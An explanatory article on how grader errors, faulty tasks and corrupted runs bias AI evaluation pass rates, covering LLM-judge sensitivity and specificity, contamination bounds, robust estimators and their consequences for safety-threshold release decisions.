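# Estimating pass rates from AI evaluations when some graders or runs are wrong

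## What a pass rate measures and how grading goes wrong

An AI evaluation is a test in which a model responds to a set of tasks and a grader decides which responses pass. The grader may be code (a suite of software tests, or a comparison with a stored answer), a person, or a second AI model, called a large language model (LLM) judge. Developers usually publish the result as one number, the share of responses that pass.

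The true pass rate, θ, is the share of responses that meet the task's requirements. The observed pass rate, q, is the share that the grader marked as passes. Readers want to know θ, but the evaluation gives them q. Epidemiologists have long had the same problem when they want to know what share of people are ill but only have the share who test positive on a screening test with known flaws.

### Sampling error, with a perfect grader

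Suppose a model gets 60% of a large pool of tasks right, and we test it once on each of 1,000 tasks drawn at random from that pool. Even if every verdict is correct, the share of passes may come out at 58.8% or 61.3%, because the 1,000 tasks are only a sample.

An estimator is a rule for turning data into a guess at an unknown quantity. Here the rule is to count the passes and divide by 1,000. If the evaluation were repeated many times with fresh tasks, the estimator's bias would be the difference between its average estimate and the true pass rate. In this case the bias is zero. The estimator's variance measures how widely the estimates would scatter around their average. For a share of n responses, the variance is θ(1 − θ)/n, which here is 0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000 = 0.00024. Its square root is the standard error, about 1.5 percentage points.

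In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) urged developers to report the standard error beside every score. The paper also gives a 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For an estimate of 60% with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, the interval is 57% to 63%. If the assumptions hold, about 95 in 100 intervals built this way contain the true rate.

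The standard error formula treats responses as independent, but they often aren't, because many benchmarks ask several questions about the same material. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller's standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points once the calculation allowed for this. The uncertainty also depends on which tasks the score is supposed to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, argues for explicit statistical models of benchmark results. Its framework, as the news site Executive Gov summarises it, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. The uncertainty in these two measures can differ greatly when a model attempts each task many times. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark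 binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) cites a result from code evaluation in which a simple interval that pooled all attempts was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones.

Estimators can be compared by their breakdown point and their efficiency. The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of contaminated data that can drive an estimator to a useless value. If a typing error changes the last of the scores 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62 to 6,200, the mean jumps to about 1,288, while the median, the middle value, stays at 60. The median of a long list has a breakdown point of 50%, while the mean's is practically zero because one bad number is enough. In exchange for this protection, the median loses some precision on clean data. Efficiency measures that loss as the variance of the best estimator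 divided by the variance of the one used. For data that follow a bell curve, the median's efficiency is about 64%, so it needs roughly 157 clean measurements to match the precision of the mean of 100.

### What wrong verdicts do to the rate

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard error bars are computed as if the grader's verdicts were true. With an imperfect grader, the whole interval can be shifted away from the true pass rate.

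Two probabilities describe a grader. Sensitivity is the probability that it passes a correct response, and specificity is the probability that it fails an incorrect one. Lee and colleagues use a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% as their illustration. Of the 600 correct responses in the running example, that judge passes 540. Of the 400 incorrect ones it fails 280 and passes 120. The total is 660 passes, an observed rate of 66% for a model whose true rate is 60%. In general:

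q = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

So the raw share estimates the judge's own probability of issuing a pass (Fiedler, 2026, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*), which equals θ for every model only if the judge is perfect. The direction of the error depends on the model as well as the judge. With these error rates, the observed rate is too high for any model with a true rate below 75% and too low for any model above it. A model with a true rate of 30% scores 48%, and one with a true rate of 90% scores 84%, so the 60-point gap between them shrinks to 36 points. The shrinkage factor, 0.6, is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information, such as a judge that passes everything.

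Even random grading mistakes can bias a pass rate. Suppose we replace 5% of the perfect grader's 1,000 verdicts, picked at random, with coin flips. On average, the 950 untouched verdicts include 570 passes and the 50 coin flips add 25, giving a pass rate of 59.5%. Coin flips pass half of the responses on average, so they move the measured rate from the true 60% towards 50%.

| What happens to a random 5% of verdicts | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed pass rate |
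|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| They become coin flips | 97.5% | 97.5% | 59.5% |
| They all become passes | 100% | 95% | 62% |
| They all become failures | 95% | 100% | 57% |

J is 0.95 in each of the three corrupted rows, so J alone gives neither the size nor the direction of the bias.

Collecting more data does not remove these biases. At 1,000 responses, a half-point bias is well within the margin of error of three points either way. At 100,000 responses, the standard error falls to about 0.15 points, so the interval around 62% runs from 61.7% to 62.3% and the interval around 59.5% runs from 59.2% to 59.8%. Both exclude the true rate of 60%. The table also assumes that corruption is equally likely to affect correct and incorrect responses. Someone who could choose which 50 of the 1,000 verdicts to falsify could put the observed rate anywhere from 55% to 65%.

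### Where corruption enters

The contamination share, ε, is the fraction of the data that may be arbitrarily wrong. It matters whether this is a fraction of verdicts, graders, runs or tasks.

A pass rate is made up of individual verdicts, and a grader can get these wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a grader that rejected the answer "96.12" because the stored answer was 96.124991… This happened on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing research results, where Anthropic's Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. The model scored 95% after researchers fixed this and other faults and gave it less restrictive software to work through, so rounding accounts for only some of the increase.

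A grader can also be biased in one direction. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared AI judges with people in checking work against a rubric, a list of requirements. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 was a strict judge that often treated optional conditions as requirements. With a bias like this, any response the judge grades could be misgraded. *LLM judges on trial*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists other biases that studies have suggested, towards models of the judge's own family, longer answers and particular styles.

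Errors can also occur in the run, which is one complete pass of a model through a set of tasks. The research group Epoch AI ran the same test on the same open models through different commercial providers. Some providers returned rate-limit errors, and others empty or truncated replies. Epoch AI scored the errors as failures in this experiment (it avoids doing so for the results on its benchmarking hub), and the affected providers' scores dropped although the models had not changed. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that as many as 6% of tasks in one setup failed because of errors in the machines running them, mostly unrelated to the model's ability.

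A corrupted run can still have the right score. When Anthropic tripled the computing resources, crashes fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the success rate barely changed because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. An odd-looking run also isn't necessarily corrupted. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at coding tasks and found that a model's pass rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked.

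Last, the task itself may be faulty, and running it again reproduces the fault. Anthropic's guide describes a task that asked for a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests looked in only one place. It also describes tasks from METR, an evaluation organisation, that told the model to reach a stated score when the grading required exceeding it, so models that followed the instructions lost marks. Such faults can be common. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in one widely used coding benchmark are broken.

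### Random, one-directional and shared errors

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) isolated random error by having an AI judge compare the same 50 pairs of answers ten times, with identical inputs and the randomness setting at zero. The judge gave the same verdict every time on 40 pairs. On the other ten, two re-runs disagreed about a third of the time, for an average flip rate of 6.4% across all 50. The overall winner was the same in all ten re-runs.

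Grading an answer repeatedly helps with only part of this kind of error. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) splits a judge's error on an answer into a systematic part, which is its average over repeated gradings, and a fluctuation around that average. Averaging reduces the fluctuation but not the systematic part, so a judge can be very consistent and still wrong. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the small model Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge across re-runs on both benchmarks tested. But on one of them, JudgeBench, swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict on 36.7% of items, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

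Grading errors that all go in one direction push the pass rate in that direction. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, exact matching, which passes an answer only if it reproduces the reference text, rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. The true pass rate was therefore 115/141, or 82%, but the observed rate was 67/141, or 48%. A looser rule, which looks for the reference text inside the answer, rejected 19 correct answers and accepted two wrong ones. Its observed rate was 98/141, or 70%, which is still 12 percentage points too low.

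Common summary scores of judge quality don't show whether a judge's errors are mostly wrongful acceptances or wrongful rejections. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) compared automatic verifiers on F1, which weights the two kinds of error equally. On one dataset, two verifiers had F1 scores too close to separate, but one wrongly rejected about 45 more criteria than the other per pass through the data. Wrongful acceptances are a particular problem for benchmarking because they inflate the scores of deficient systems.

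Graders can also share errors. Say three graders are each wrong on 10% of responses, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 2.8% of responses (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If all three fail on the same responses, the majority is still wrong on 10%, and their agreement is falsely reassuring. Real panels fall in between. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* found that the sets of errors made by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Runs can share errors too. Anthropic's guide warns that attempts which all fail for lack of memory are not independent evidence about the model.

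Coordinated errors are errors that push in the same direction or fall on the same responses. They can come from a shared cause without anyone planning them.

### When a decision hangs on the figure

An error of two percentage points is harmless for many purposes, but it matters when a rule depends on a threshold. xAI, which develops the Grok models, included such a rule in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025). A system could be deployed only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal set of biology and chemistry questions. (The version effective from 30 June 2026, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), refers to risk tiers and safety margins and gives no such figure.) AI judges already produce numbers of this kind. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports violation rates between 0.00 and 0.02 on a different test, which used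 several thousand requests that Grok should refuse and a separate model to decide whether it had.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats such a release decision as a hypothesis test. The test starts by assuming that the failure rate is at or above the threshold, and the developer certifies the model only if the data provide strong evidence against that assumption. If the assumption is true, a typical test has at most a 5% chance of wrongly certifying the model.

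Suppose the threshold is 5% and the true failure rate is 6%. The grader never flags a proper refusal, but its specificity is 80%, so it misses one harmful answer in five. The observed failure rate is then 0.8 × 6% = 4.8%, just under the threshold. With 1,000 responses, a standard test that doesn't correct for grader errors certifies this model about 8% of the time, compared with about 0.2% with a perfect grader. With 100,000 responses, the uncorrected test certifies it about 90% of the time, because more data makes the estimate more precise but leaves it centered on 4.8%.

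An even smaller grading error can cause the opposite mistake and keep a model that meets the rule from being released. If the true failure rate is 3% and the grader has perfect specificity but a sensitivity of 97%, it wrongly flags 3% of the proper refusals. Since these make up 97% of all responses, the false alarms raise the observed failure rate to 5.9%, nearly double the true rate.

Feng and colleagues adjust the threshold for the grader's errors. For the grader that misses one harmful answer in five, the threshold drops from 5% to 4%, so a measured rate of 4.8% no longer passes. But this adjustment requires the grader's error rates, which can't be determined from one grader's verdicts alone.

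## Proofs about a single list of verdicts

An evaluator who hasn't measured a grader's error rates may still be willing to assume that at most some fraction of the verdicts, such as 5%, are corrupted. This assumption isn't enough to correct the observed pass rate, but it bounds how far the true rate can be from it.

### The range of true rates

The statistician Peter Huber proposed the usual model of partly bad data in 1964. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, write it as a mixture: each observation comes from the process of interest with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary source with probability ε. For pass/fail data, the process of interest is a correct verdict, which is a pass with probability θ. The arbitrary source could be a crashed test suite that fails everything, a judge that passes everything, or a coin flip. For the pass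 rate, all that matters is the share of the source's verdicts that are passes. Call this share a. Then:

q = (1 − ε)θ + εa

Solving for the true rate gives:

θ = (q − εa)/(1 − ε)

We don't know a, but it has to lie between 0 and 1. If the source passes everything (a = 1), some of the observed passes are undeserved and the true rate is as low as it can be. If it fails everything (a = 0), the true rate is as high as it can be. So:

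(q − ε)/(1 − ε) ≤ θ ≤ q/(1 − ε)

If the lower end of the range falls below 0, we set it to 0, and if the upper end rises above 1, we set it to 1. For an observed rate of 62% and a contamination share of 5%, the lower end is 0.57/0.95 = 60.0% and the upper end is 0.62/0.95 = 65.3%.

The earlier example of a model with a true rate of 60% provides a check. When passes replaced 5% of its verdicts, the observed rate was 62%, and the true rate is at the bottom of the range. When failures replaced them, the observed rate was 57%, and the true rate is at the top of the range, which runs from 54.7% to 60.0%. When coin flips replaced them, the observed rate was 59.5%, and the true rate is well inside the range of 57.4% to 62.6%.

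The economists Horowitz and Manski published the general theory behind this range in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (1995). The formula and its proof had already appeared in their working paper, *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (1992). They also proved that the range is tight, meaning that no method can narrow it without further information. With pass/fail data, the verdicts can't rule out any rate in the range, because for each rate there is a source that would explain them. For a rate of 63%, a = (0.62 − 0.95 × 0.63)/0.05 = 0.43, so a source that passes 43% of what it handles would produce the observed 62%.

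The formula also implies that the range for a smaller ε lies inside the range for a larger one, so an upper limit on ε is enough to compute a valid range. The range always includes the observed rate, so no one can prove from the list of verdicts alone that it contains errors.

The calculations so far treat q as known exactly. With 1,000 verdicts, q has a standard error of 1.5 points, and dividing by 0.95 raises this to 1.6 points at each end of the range. Adding 1.96 standard errors on both sides widens the range of 60.0%–65.3% to 56.8%–68.4%. With 100,000 verdicts, the widened range is 59.7%–65.6%. More data shrinks the margin for sampling error, but the range always stays at least 5.3 points wide.

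### Errors that depend on the response

In Huber's model, the bad source is equally likely to affect a correct response and an incorrect one. Many graders aren't like this. For example, the exact-matching grader described earlier made all its errors on correct answers.

Horowitz and Manski derive a second range for this case, in which the errors may fall anywhere. Let t be the pass rate among the untouched verdicts. Among the corrupted ones, let a be the share marked as passes, as before, and b the share that should have been. Then q = (1 − ε)t + εa and θ = (1 − ε)t + εb. Subtracting one from the other gives:

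θ = q + ε(b − a)

Since b − a can be anything from −1 to 1, the true rate lies between q − ε and q + ε. For q = 62% and ε = 5%, the range is 57% to 67%, nearly twice as wide as under Huber's model.

The narrow range can exclude the true pass rate in cases that require the wide one. The exact-matching grader got 48 of 141 verdicts (34.0%) wrong, and its observed pass rate was 47.5%. Putting 34.0% into the narrow formula gives an upper end of 72.0%, but the true pass rate was 81.6%. The wide formula gives a range of 13.5% to 81.6%, which just includes it.

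The narrow formula fails here because its ε is the share of verdicts issued without regard to the response, not the share of wrong verdicts. Some verdicts issued that way are right by luck. Under Huber's model, a correct response passes with probability 1 − ε + εa, and an incorrect one fails with probability 1 − εa. Adding these and subtracting 1 gives Youden's J, which equals 1 − ε. So any grader with fixed error rates and a positive J fits Huber's model if ε is set to 1 − J. The exact-matching grader has a sensitivity of 58.3% and a specificity of 100%, so J is 0.583 and ε is 41.7%. With that ε, the narrow formula gives a range of 9.9% to 81.6%, which contains the true value. Someone who assumes "at most 5%" therefore has to specify whether that means wrong verdicts or verdicts issued without regard to the response. If it means wrong verdicts, the safe range is q ± ε.

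Horowitz and Manski worked out both ranges for a US household income survey. In the published figures, 51.5% of households had an income below $30,000 in 1989, but up to 12.1% of households had not taken part or had not answered fully, and the Census Bureau had filled in the gaps with its own estimates. Among the households that answered fully, the share below $30,000 could be between 44.8% and 58.6%. For all households, with no assumption about the rest, it could be between 39.4% and 63.6%.

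A deliberate attack is an extreme case of errors that depend on the response. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) describes the model that has become standard in recent work, in which an adversary sees the clean sample and then chooses which points to replace. For verdicts, this model gives the same range, q ± ε.

### Why the usual robust estimators don't help

Statisticians have many estimators for data that contain outliers or come from distributions that occasionally produce extreme values. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) surveys several, including the trimmed mean and median-of-means. In such data, one bad entry, like the mistyped score of 6,200, can distort the average by any amount, so it makes sense to give up some precision for protection.

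A verdict is always 0 or 1, so one false verdict in 1,000 moves the average by at most 0.1 percentage points. The plain average therefore already has the protection it needs against false verdicts, and the alternatives make the estimate worse.

The median of a list of zeros and ones is 0 or 1 (or 0.5 in an exact tie). The median is therefore 1, or 100%, both for a model that passes 51% of tasks and for one that passes 99%.

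The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the lowest and highest values and averages the rest. Suppose we trim 10% from each end of a clean list with 600 passes and 400 failures. This removes 100 failures and 100 passes, leaving 500 passes among 800 verdicts, or 62.5%, which is 2.5 points above the true rate of 60%. For a model with a true rate of 90%, the same trimming removes every failure and gives an estimate of 100%.

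*Robust multivariate mean estimation* (2019) explains that trimming is appealing because it withstands an adversary who makes the corrupted points very large or very small. An adversary can't do that with verdicts, and a false pass looks exactly like a real one, so trimming removes some of each. It also magnifies the errors that remain. If 20 failures become passes, the average rises by 2 points, from 60% to 62%, but the trimmed mean rises by 2.5 points, from 62.5% to 65%.

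Lugosi and Mendelson analyse a variant that pulls extreme values in to a cutoff instead of dropping them, and estimates the cutoffs from half of the data. It does no harm to verdicts, but only because it normally leaves them unchanged. When passes and failures are both reasonably common, the cutoffs are 0 and 1, and the result is the plain average of the other half.

Median-of-means looks more promising. It splits the data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of these averages. If most blocks are clean, the median should be close to what clean data would give. But each corrupted point could land in a different block, so guaranteeing that most blocks are clean takes more than twice as many blocks as there are corrupted points, as Laforgue, Staerman and Clémençon (2020) point out in *Generalization Bounds in the Presence of Outliers*.

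If 50 of 1,000 verdicts are corrupted at random and the verdicts are split into 20 blocks of 50, each block has a chance of about 0.95^50, or 8%, of being clean, so we should expect one or two clean blocks. If the errors all shift verdicts in the same direction, the averages of the other blocks shift that way too, and so does the median. Median-of-means is then about as biased as the plain average, and noisier. Lugosi and Mendelson report a result that, on clean data and for suitable block sizes, the variance of median-of-means approaches π/2 times that of the average, which is an efficiency of about 64%.

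Smaller blocks don't rescue the method. To guarantee a clean majority with 50 corrupted verdicts, we need at least 101 blocks, which means at most nine verdicts in each. A block of nine can only average 0/9, 1/9, 2/9 and so on. With 111 such blocks and a true rate of 60%, the median comes out at 5/9 (55.6%) a little under two thirds of the time and at 6/9 (66.7%) nearly all of the rest. It almost never lands near 60%, even when every verdict is correct. Collecting more verdicts doesn't help either. Laforgue and colleagues note that if the number of outliers grows in proportion to the data, the blocks have to stay the same size, and the guarantee stops improving. (Blocks become useful when the corruption is confined to a minority of whole runs.)

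The table compares the methods on a list of 1,000 verdicts with 600 correct passes. The last column shows how many verdicts an adversary would have to change to push the estimate to 100%.

| Estimator | Clean list | After 20 false passes | Changes needed to reach 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 60% | 62% | 400 |
| Trimmed mean, 10% from each end | 62.5% | 65% | 300 |
| Median-of-means, 20 blocks | about 60% | about 62% | roughly 200 |
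| Median | 100% | 100% | 0 |

So the usual ranking by breakdown point is reversed, and the average is the hardest to push to the limit.

More generally, cleverer estimators are unlikely to help much. If the order of the verdicts carries no information, the only useful number in a list of a given length is the count of passes. The median and the trimmed mean are both functions of that count, so they can't provide more information about the errors than the plain average does.

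*Robust fitting of the binomial model* (Ruckstuhl and Welsh, 2001) found that the maximum likelihood estimator, which here is the plain average, is quite robust and cannot be improved on when each observation is a single trial, though it can be when each observation is a count from several trials. *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (Bateni and Dalalyan, 2019) studied data that fall into categories, such as votes in an election where a few constituencies have rigged their results. It compared five models of corruption, ranging from Huber's to one with an adversary who sees the data first. For two categories, its bound on the expected error of the plain average works out to 0.71/√n + ε, where n is the number of verdicts and ε is the fraction corrupted. This bound holds even against the adversary. With 1,000 verdicts and 5% corruption,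 the expected error is at most 2.2 + 5 = 7.2 percentage points.

Under Huber's model, someone who knows ε can slightly reduce the worst-case error by reporting the middle of the range. With an observed pass rate of 62% and an ε of 5%, the middle is 62.6%, which is at most 2.6 points from the truth, while the observed rate could be off by 3.3 points. No estimator can guarantee an error below 2.6 points for every true rate. Chen and colleagues use a lower bound based on pairs of distributions that differ by no more than ε/(1 − ε), because corruption can make such a pair look identical. For pass rates, ε/(1 − ε) is the width of the range, here 5.3 points, and any single guess must miss one end by at least half of that. If the errors may fall anywhere, the range is q ± ε and the plain average is already in the middle.

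### When nobody knows how many verdicts are wrong

So far, the evaluator has had a value or a limit for ε. Cho, Luo and Gao (2025), in *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion*, asked what happens to confidence intervals without that knowledge. Their central example is an identity:

10% pass rate = 0.9 × (0% pass rate) + 0.1 × (100% pass rate)

Imagine two evaluations. In one, the model gets 10% of tasks right and the grader is perfect. In the other, the model gets every task wrong, but a faulty grader passes a random 10% of responses. In both, each verdict is independently a pass with probability 10%, so the two lists of verdicts have the same distribution, however long they are.

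Any method for computing a confidence interval starts from the list, so it works the same way in both cases. A valid 95% interval must include 10% at least 95% of the time, because that may be the true pass rate, and it must include 0% at least 95% of the time for the same reason. It must therefore include both at least 90% of the time, and whenever it does, it is at least 10 percentage points wide. The standard interval from a million verdicts would run from 9.94% to 10.06%, which contains the true rate for the first evaluation but is far from the second's true rate of 0%.

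Collecting more verdicts can't determine which explanation is right, because each new verdict fits both equally well. Chen and colleagues make the related point that ε can't be estimated at all when the bad source could be anything.

Cho and colleagues proved that an interval that must stay valid for every ε up to some fixed ceiling has to be long even when the data are perfectly clean (ε = 0). The evaluator doesn't know that the data are clean, so the interval has to allow for corruption that might have happened.

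Pass/fail data are an unusually bad case. For measurements that follow a bell curve of known width, earlier work by Luo and Gao showed that an interval can still shrink to nothing without knowledge of ε, but extremely slowly. On clean data its length is proportional to 1/√(log n) instead of the usual 1/√n. Going from 1,000 measurements to a million cuts 1/√(log n) from 0.38 to 0.27, and 1/√n from 0.032 to 0.001. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extended this to measurements with many dimensions and found a similar loss of precision. Corruption that shifts the centre of a bell curve far enough will distort its known shape, but a list of single verdicts has no such shape.

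Cho and colleagues show that an estimator can achieve the best possible rate of error without using ε, and for single verdicts the plain average does so. But an evaluator who doesn't know ε can't attach a valid margin of error to the estimate.

### Why rates near 0 or 100% are easier

Cho and colleagues also construct an interval for pass/fail data that needs only a ceiling on ε, which they call ε_max. Under Huber's model, at least a share 1 − ε_max of the true passes survives corruption on average. So q is at least (1 − ε_max)θ, and θ is at most q/(1 − ε_max). The same argument for failures gives the lower end, because 1 − q is at least (1 − ε_max)(1 − θ). These bounds are the ends of Horowitz and Manski's range with ε_max in place of ε. The interval adds a margin for sampling error.

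For most observed rates, the ceiling determines the width of the range. With a ceiling of 20%, an observed rate of 62% gives a range of 52.5% to 77.5% before the sampling margin is added. But an observed rate of 1% gives a range of only 0 to 1.25%. False passes are recorded as passes, so there can't be many of them when almost no passes are recorded. There can't be many unrecorded true passes either, because random corruption would have left most true passes unchanged.

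When every verdict is a failure and ε is below one half, Cho and colleagues give an interval from 0 to 4 log(2/α)/n for the true pass rate, where α is the accepted chance of error. For 1,000 failures and 95% confidence, the upper end is 1.5%. In general, the shortest possible interval has a length of the order of min(θ, 1 − θ) + 1/n + ε, so it is short when the true rate is close to 0 or 1 and few verdicts are corrupted.

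This matters for safety tests, where developers hope for rates near zero. In the release example above, the grader missed one harmful answer in five and never flagged a proper refusal, so J is 0.8 and Huber's ε is 20%. The observed rate of harmful answers was 4.8%. The range for the true rate is then 0 to 4.8/0.8 = 6%, which includes the actual 6% and doesn't support a claim that the rate is below 5%. The observed rate would have to be under 4% to support that claim, which is the same threshold that Feng and colleagues' adjustment gives. But their method uses the grader's individual error rates, while this one uses only a limit on the sum of those rates.

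The advantage near zero depends heavily on Huber's assumption that errors occur regardless of the response. If up to 20% of all verdicts could instead be wrong, on any responses, the true rate of harmful answers could be as high as 24.8%. A low observed rate is weak evidence of safety if a model's harmful answers are mostly ones the grader can't recognise.

### What a limit on ε buys

Without any limit, every true rate from 0 to 100% is compatible with the verdicts. The table shows how much a limit narrows this range when the observed rate is 62% and sampling error is negligible.

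| Limit on ε | Errors strike regardless of the response | Errors may fall anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61.6% to 62.6% | 61% to 63% |
| 5% | 60.0% to 65.3% | 57% to 67% |
| 10% | 57.8% to 68.9% | 52% to 72% |
| 20% | 52.5% to 77.5% | 42% to 82% |
| 40% | 36.7% to 100% | 22% to 100% |

One end of the range reaches 0% or 100% once ε equals q or 1 − q, whichever is smaller. For a model that scores 62%, the upper end reaches 100% when ε is 38%. For a model that scores 97%, an ε of 3% or more is enough to make the verdicts consistent with a perfect score.

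Horowitz and Manski think researchers should report such ranges instead of a single robust estimate. Reporting a range requires a limit on ε, which researchers may have no good way of choosing. Horowitz and Manski anticipate this objection and reply that a single estimate needs the limit too, because without one nobody can say how far off the estimate might be. They seem right, at least for pass rates. They cite a handbook on robust statistics that puts gross errors at 1–10% of routine data, but there's no particular reason to expect an AI judge's error rate to fall within that band, so the limit has to come from evidence about the grader in question.

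A limit on corrupted verdicts can also settle which of two models is better. Suppose one scores 62% and another 66%, and up to 5% of each model's verdicts may be corrupted. Under Huber's model, their ranges are 60.0%–65.3% and 64.2%–69.5%, which overlap, so the order is uncertain. Ignoring sampling error, the observed gap must exceed ε to settle the order under Huber's model, or 2ε if errors may fall anywhere.

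This is too pessimistic if the same fault affects both models equally. With the same ε and the same a, the term εa cancels when we subtract the observed rates, so the true gap is the observed gap divided by 1 − ε. An observed gap of 4 points then means a true gap of between 4 and 4.2 points, even though each model's own rate is uncertain by more than 5 points. The terms don't cancel if the grader treats the two models differently, for instance by favouring answers from its own model family.

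## Proofs about repeated runs, some of them corrupted

Evaluators often run a model on the same benchmark several times. Some faults, such as the provider errors described earlier, corrupt whole runs and leave the others intact. In that case, the evaluator can compare runs with each other, and the unavoidable error in the estimated pass rate is much smaller than with a single list of verdicts.

Suppose there are R runs of k tasks each, and faults corrupt at most a share ε of the runs. In an uncorrupted run, each verdict is a pass with probability θ, independently of the others, so the number of passes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in k tosses of a biased coin. By the earlier formula for the standard error, the scores of uncorrupted runs have a standard deviation of √(θ(1 − θ)/k). For a true rate of 60% and 100 tasks, this is 4.9 percentage points, so about 95%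 of uncorrupted runs score between 50% and 70%. A score of 100% is about eight standard deviations above the true rate.

This formula fits runs that each draw fresh tasks. If all runs use the same tasks, scores from uncorrupted runs usually lie closer together. For example, a model might always pass 50 of a benchmark's 100 tasks, never pass 30, and pass each of the other 20 half the time. Its true rate on these tasks is 60%, but only the results on those 20 tasks vary from run to run, so the standard deviation is 2.2 points instead of the 4.9 given by the binomial formula. A corrupted run is then easier to spot. The proofs below use the binomial formula.

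### Why a corrupted run has little room

Jain and Orlitsky (2019), in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, give an example in which an adversary controls one of three runs and the evaluator averages the two scores closest to each other. If the honest runs score 58% and 62% and the adversary reports 100%, the estimate is 60%. The adversary does better by reporting 63%, which raises the estimate to 62.5%. The corrupted run can influence the estimate only if it is close to an honest run, and honest runs are usually close to the truth.

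The same reasoning works for many runs. If the corrupted runs stay within c standard deviations of the true rate, they can move the average of all runs by at most ε × c × √(θ(1 − θ)/k). With 15% of runs corrupted, c = 2 and 100 tasks per run, the standard deviation is 4.9 points and the limit is 0.15 × 2 × 4.9, or about 1.5 points. With 10,000 tasks per run, it is 0.15 points. Runs further from the true rate could move the average more, but the evaluator can see them and limit their influence. The evaluator can't do this with individual verdicts, so if 15% of them may be wrong, the possible error stays at 15 points however many there are.

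### The ε/√k limit

*Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) was motivated by data collected from millions of phones, some of them controlled by an adversary. It lets the adversary choose the corrupted batches after seeing the honest ones. Qiao and Valiant proved that the best achievable error is of order ε/√k, even with infinitely many batches, where ε is the fraction of batches that are corrupted and k is the number of samples in each batch.

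The proof that no method can do better uses evaluations of two different models that produce identical data. The models' true pass rates lie on either side of 50%, ε/√(2k) apart. For ε = 15% and k = 100, the rates are 49.5% and 50.5%. This gap is small compared with the 5-point spread of honest scores, so the two models produce almost the same mix of scores, with a few more low-scoring runs from the weaker model and a few more high-scoring runs from the stronger one.

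The adversary then uses the corrupted runs to supply the missing high scores in the first evaluation and the missing low scores in the second. Every score is now equally common in both evaluations, so the evaluator can't tell which model produced the data. Any estimate must be wrong by at least half the gap for one of the two models. *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2020) gives this minimum error as ε/(2√(2k)), which is about 0.5 points here.

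This construction gives the right order of magnitude but understates what an adversary can do. Two evaluations can produce identical data whenever their honest score distributions differ by no more than ε/(1 − ε), the criterion used above for single verdicts. If honest scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4.9 points, 15% corruption can hide a gap of 2.2 points, so no method can guarantee an error below 1.1 points.

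Qiao and Valiant also give a method that achieves the ε/√k rate. It counts how many runs have no passes, one pass, two passes and so on, then looks for a narrow band of pass rates whose binomial distributions can reproduce those counts to within about 2ε. If all honest runs have the same true rate and fewer than 1 in 900 runs are corrupted, the error is at most about 60ε/√k. Corruption alone shifts a plain average by at most ε, so this guarantee is an improvement only for runs of more than 3,600 tasks.

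Jain and Orlitsky's 2019 method is much faster for data with many categories, and it works in principle for any corrupted share below one half. Its error is larger than the limit by a factor of about √(log(1/ε)). The method gives each run a corruption score, which is zero if the run's result is near the median of all runs and the squared distance from the median otherwise. It then deletes runs at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores, until the total score is low enough. Each deletion has at least a 95% chance of removing a corrupted run.

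Here too, the constants in the proof are too cautious for a typical evaluation. "Near the median" means within 3√(ln(6e/ε)/k), which is 65 percentage points for ε = 15% and 100 tasks. If the median is 61%, a run that reports 100% is 39 points away and gets a score of zero, so the method doesn't flag it. The runs would need about 280 tasks each before it did. In simulations, though, the method did nearly as well as one that knew which batches were corrupted. The theorems are better evidence of how error falls with run length than of how large the error will be for 20 runs of 100 tasks.

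### More runs or longer runs

Cho and colleagues worked out how the error depends on the true rate and the number of runs as well. Up to a constant factor, the best achievable error is:

√(θ(1 − θ)/k) × (1/√R + ε) + (1/k) × (1/R + ε)

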